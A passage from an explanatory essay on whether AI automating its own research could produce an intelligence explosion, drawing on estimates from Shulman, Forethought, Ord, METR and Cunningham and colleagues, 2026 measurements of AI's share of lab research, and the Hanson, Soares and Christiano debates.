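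These guesses imply very different minimum values of *r* for the loop to accelerate. Suppose progress is proportional to labour^*a* when computation is fixed. If researchers have to be *N* times as fast to double progress, *a* is log 2/log *N*. Automation produces acceleration only if *a* × *r* is more than 1, so *r* would have to be above 1.8 by METR's guess, 2.3 by Redwood's and 5.3 by Anthropic's. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, so only the top of their range exceeds even the lowest of these thresholds.

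This comparison is rough, because *a* may change as researchers get faster, and speeding researchers up is different from adding more of them or making them cleverer. But it suggests that software research alone, on a fixed stock of chips, probably wouldn't produce an explosion. Companies are adding chips, however, and more capable models help them earn and raise the money to buy them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI systems fully improve themselves and only computation limits the pace.

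### Retraining takes time

Some improvements to a training recipe have no effect until a company trains another model, which currently takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how much this would slow software progress. In its middle estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. This corresponds to an *r* of 1.25 in Shulman's model.

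To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company also has to halve the training time. It can use one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, which lowers *r* to 1.2. Acceleration takes about 20% longer but doesn't stop. The delay matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very fast. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace without counting retraining, the company would need two with retraining included.

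That calculation assumes training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days and software efficiency is already doubling about once a month. In its simple spreadsheet, efficiency became infinite within a finite time, as it does in Shulman's model when *r* is above 1. In one typical case this took 5 months without retraining, 16 months with it, and 10 months with retraining if the first training run took 30 days instead of 100. Forethought concluded that an explosion in under 10 months was unlikely unless training became much shorter beforehand, or companies could improve existing models enough without retraining from scratch.

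AI developers can improve a model considerably without training a new one from scratch, since fine-tuning and better tools take effect much sooner. The owner of an em (an emulated human brain) would have a similar advantage, because an altered copy could start work at once.

Even so, each round of improvement probably has some minimum length. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this minimum would limit the growth rate. If every round doubled efficiency and took at least a month, efficiency couldn't grow more than about 4,000-fold a year, however many researchers there were. Growth would accelerate until it reached this rate, hold steady, and then level off as the technology approached its limits. For ems, the minimum might come from the long tests needed to judge whether an altered copy is still sane.

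Progress could also stall because automation helps with only some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to contribute most where a program can easily check the results, such as making code run faster. By Amdahl's law, if such code accounted for half the cost of training, eliminating that cost would only double efficiency. They think growth is likely to come in spurts, with rapid progress on the easily checked work until the rest holds it back.

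### Measurements from 2026

AI systems are taking part in their own improvement. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code at Anthropic that came from AI systems rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

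Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to judge whether the loop could sustain itself. Past models suggest that raising the score by one point takes about 15% more efficiency. If *r* is 1, a 15% gain in efficiency needs a 15% increase in research effort. So a new model that scores one point higher must make research at least 15% more productive, or the next point will take longer.

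The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made research four times as productive, productivity has grown by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate. The fourfold figure comes from staff describing their own work, and METR notes that Anthropic puts the gain for its research and development as a whole at "well short of" twofold. A twofold gain would be a little over 4% per point.

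These are averages over more than a year, and the contribution of each point has probably been rising. A model that can finish a day's work by itself changes research much more than one that completes lines of code. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out the loop becoming self-sustaining soon.

Progress has already sped up by some measures. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's figures for its own models on this index. Scores rose by about 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 a year afterwards. If the trend changes at Opus 4.6 instead, the later rate is 67.4 points a year, more than four times the earlier one. Both later rates depend heavily on Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The essay adds that Mythos was probably larger than its predecessors, so the jump may reflect extra computation and may not last.

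### Hanson, Soares and Christiano

Hanson expected ems to improve through many small gains. He also thought the first successful project would start selling ems once they cost less than human workers, because the revenue would be irresistible even if selling them risked leaks. Sales might help the project pull ahead, but he thought customers and regulators could take months or years to accept the product, which would give other firms time to catch up. Anyone who bought or rented ems would also share the benefit of making them cheaper.

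Shulman thought the leader could keep more of the benefit. Its ems could quickly write books, music and games, which the project could sell online without saying who made them. It could spend the profits on hardware for its own research. Each gain in efficiency would then add more researchers to the leading project than to a smaller rival, because it would apply to more hardware.

AI companies have mostly behaved as Hanson expected. They sell access to their models, and customers and competitors use them for research. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. But companies also use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and a short lead would become more valuable if progress accelerated. At ten times the current pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate.

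In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued online about how such a loop would start. Soares said that recursive self-improvement was easier to start "in a clean mind than in a huge opaque model". He thought such self-improvement might not matter until after the most dangerous period, and his argument didn't depend on it. He expected AI to cross other thresholds suddenly, much as human ancestors crossed some threshold that chimpanzees did not.

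Since then, huge opaque models have started to do a large share of the research on their successors. They mostly edit code and training recipes, which people can read, so their opaque weights have been less of an obstacle than Soares's comparison might suggest. He could still be right that a clean design would make self-improvement easier, because nobody has built one with comparable abilities. The Mythos jump comes closest to a sudden threshold in these measurements, but a larger model would explain much of it.

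Christiano expected AI to improve AI through ordinary research. The AI would try lots of things, take small steps and rely heavily on imitating people, and other companies could copy what it found. He thought AI would take over some parts of the work while people still added value in others. So he expected progress to speed up over years rather than decades, with no single moment when the loop became self-sustaining.

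The automated researchers of 2025 and 2026 fit this description well, as does the gradual rise in the share of research that AI completes. Christiano was less specific about whether the process would eventually become explosive, and the evidence so far covers only its early stages.

He also predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other work, and probably about a trillion. In July 2026, METR thought the doubling could come within the next year or so.
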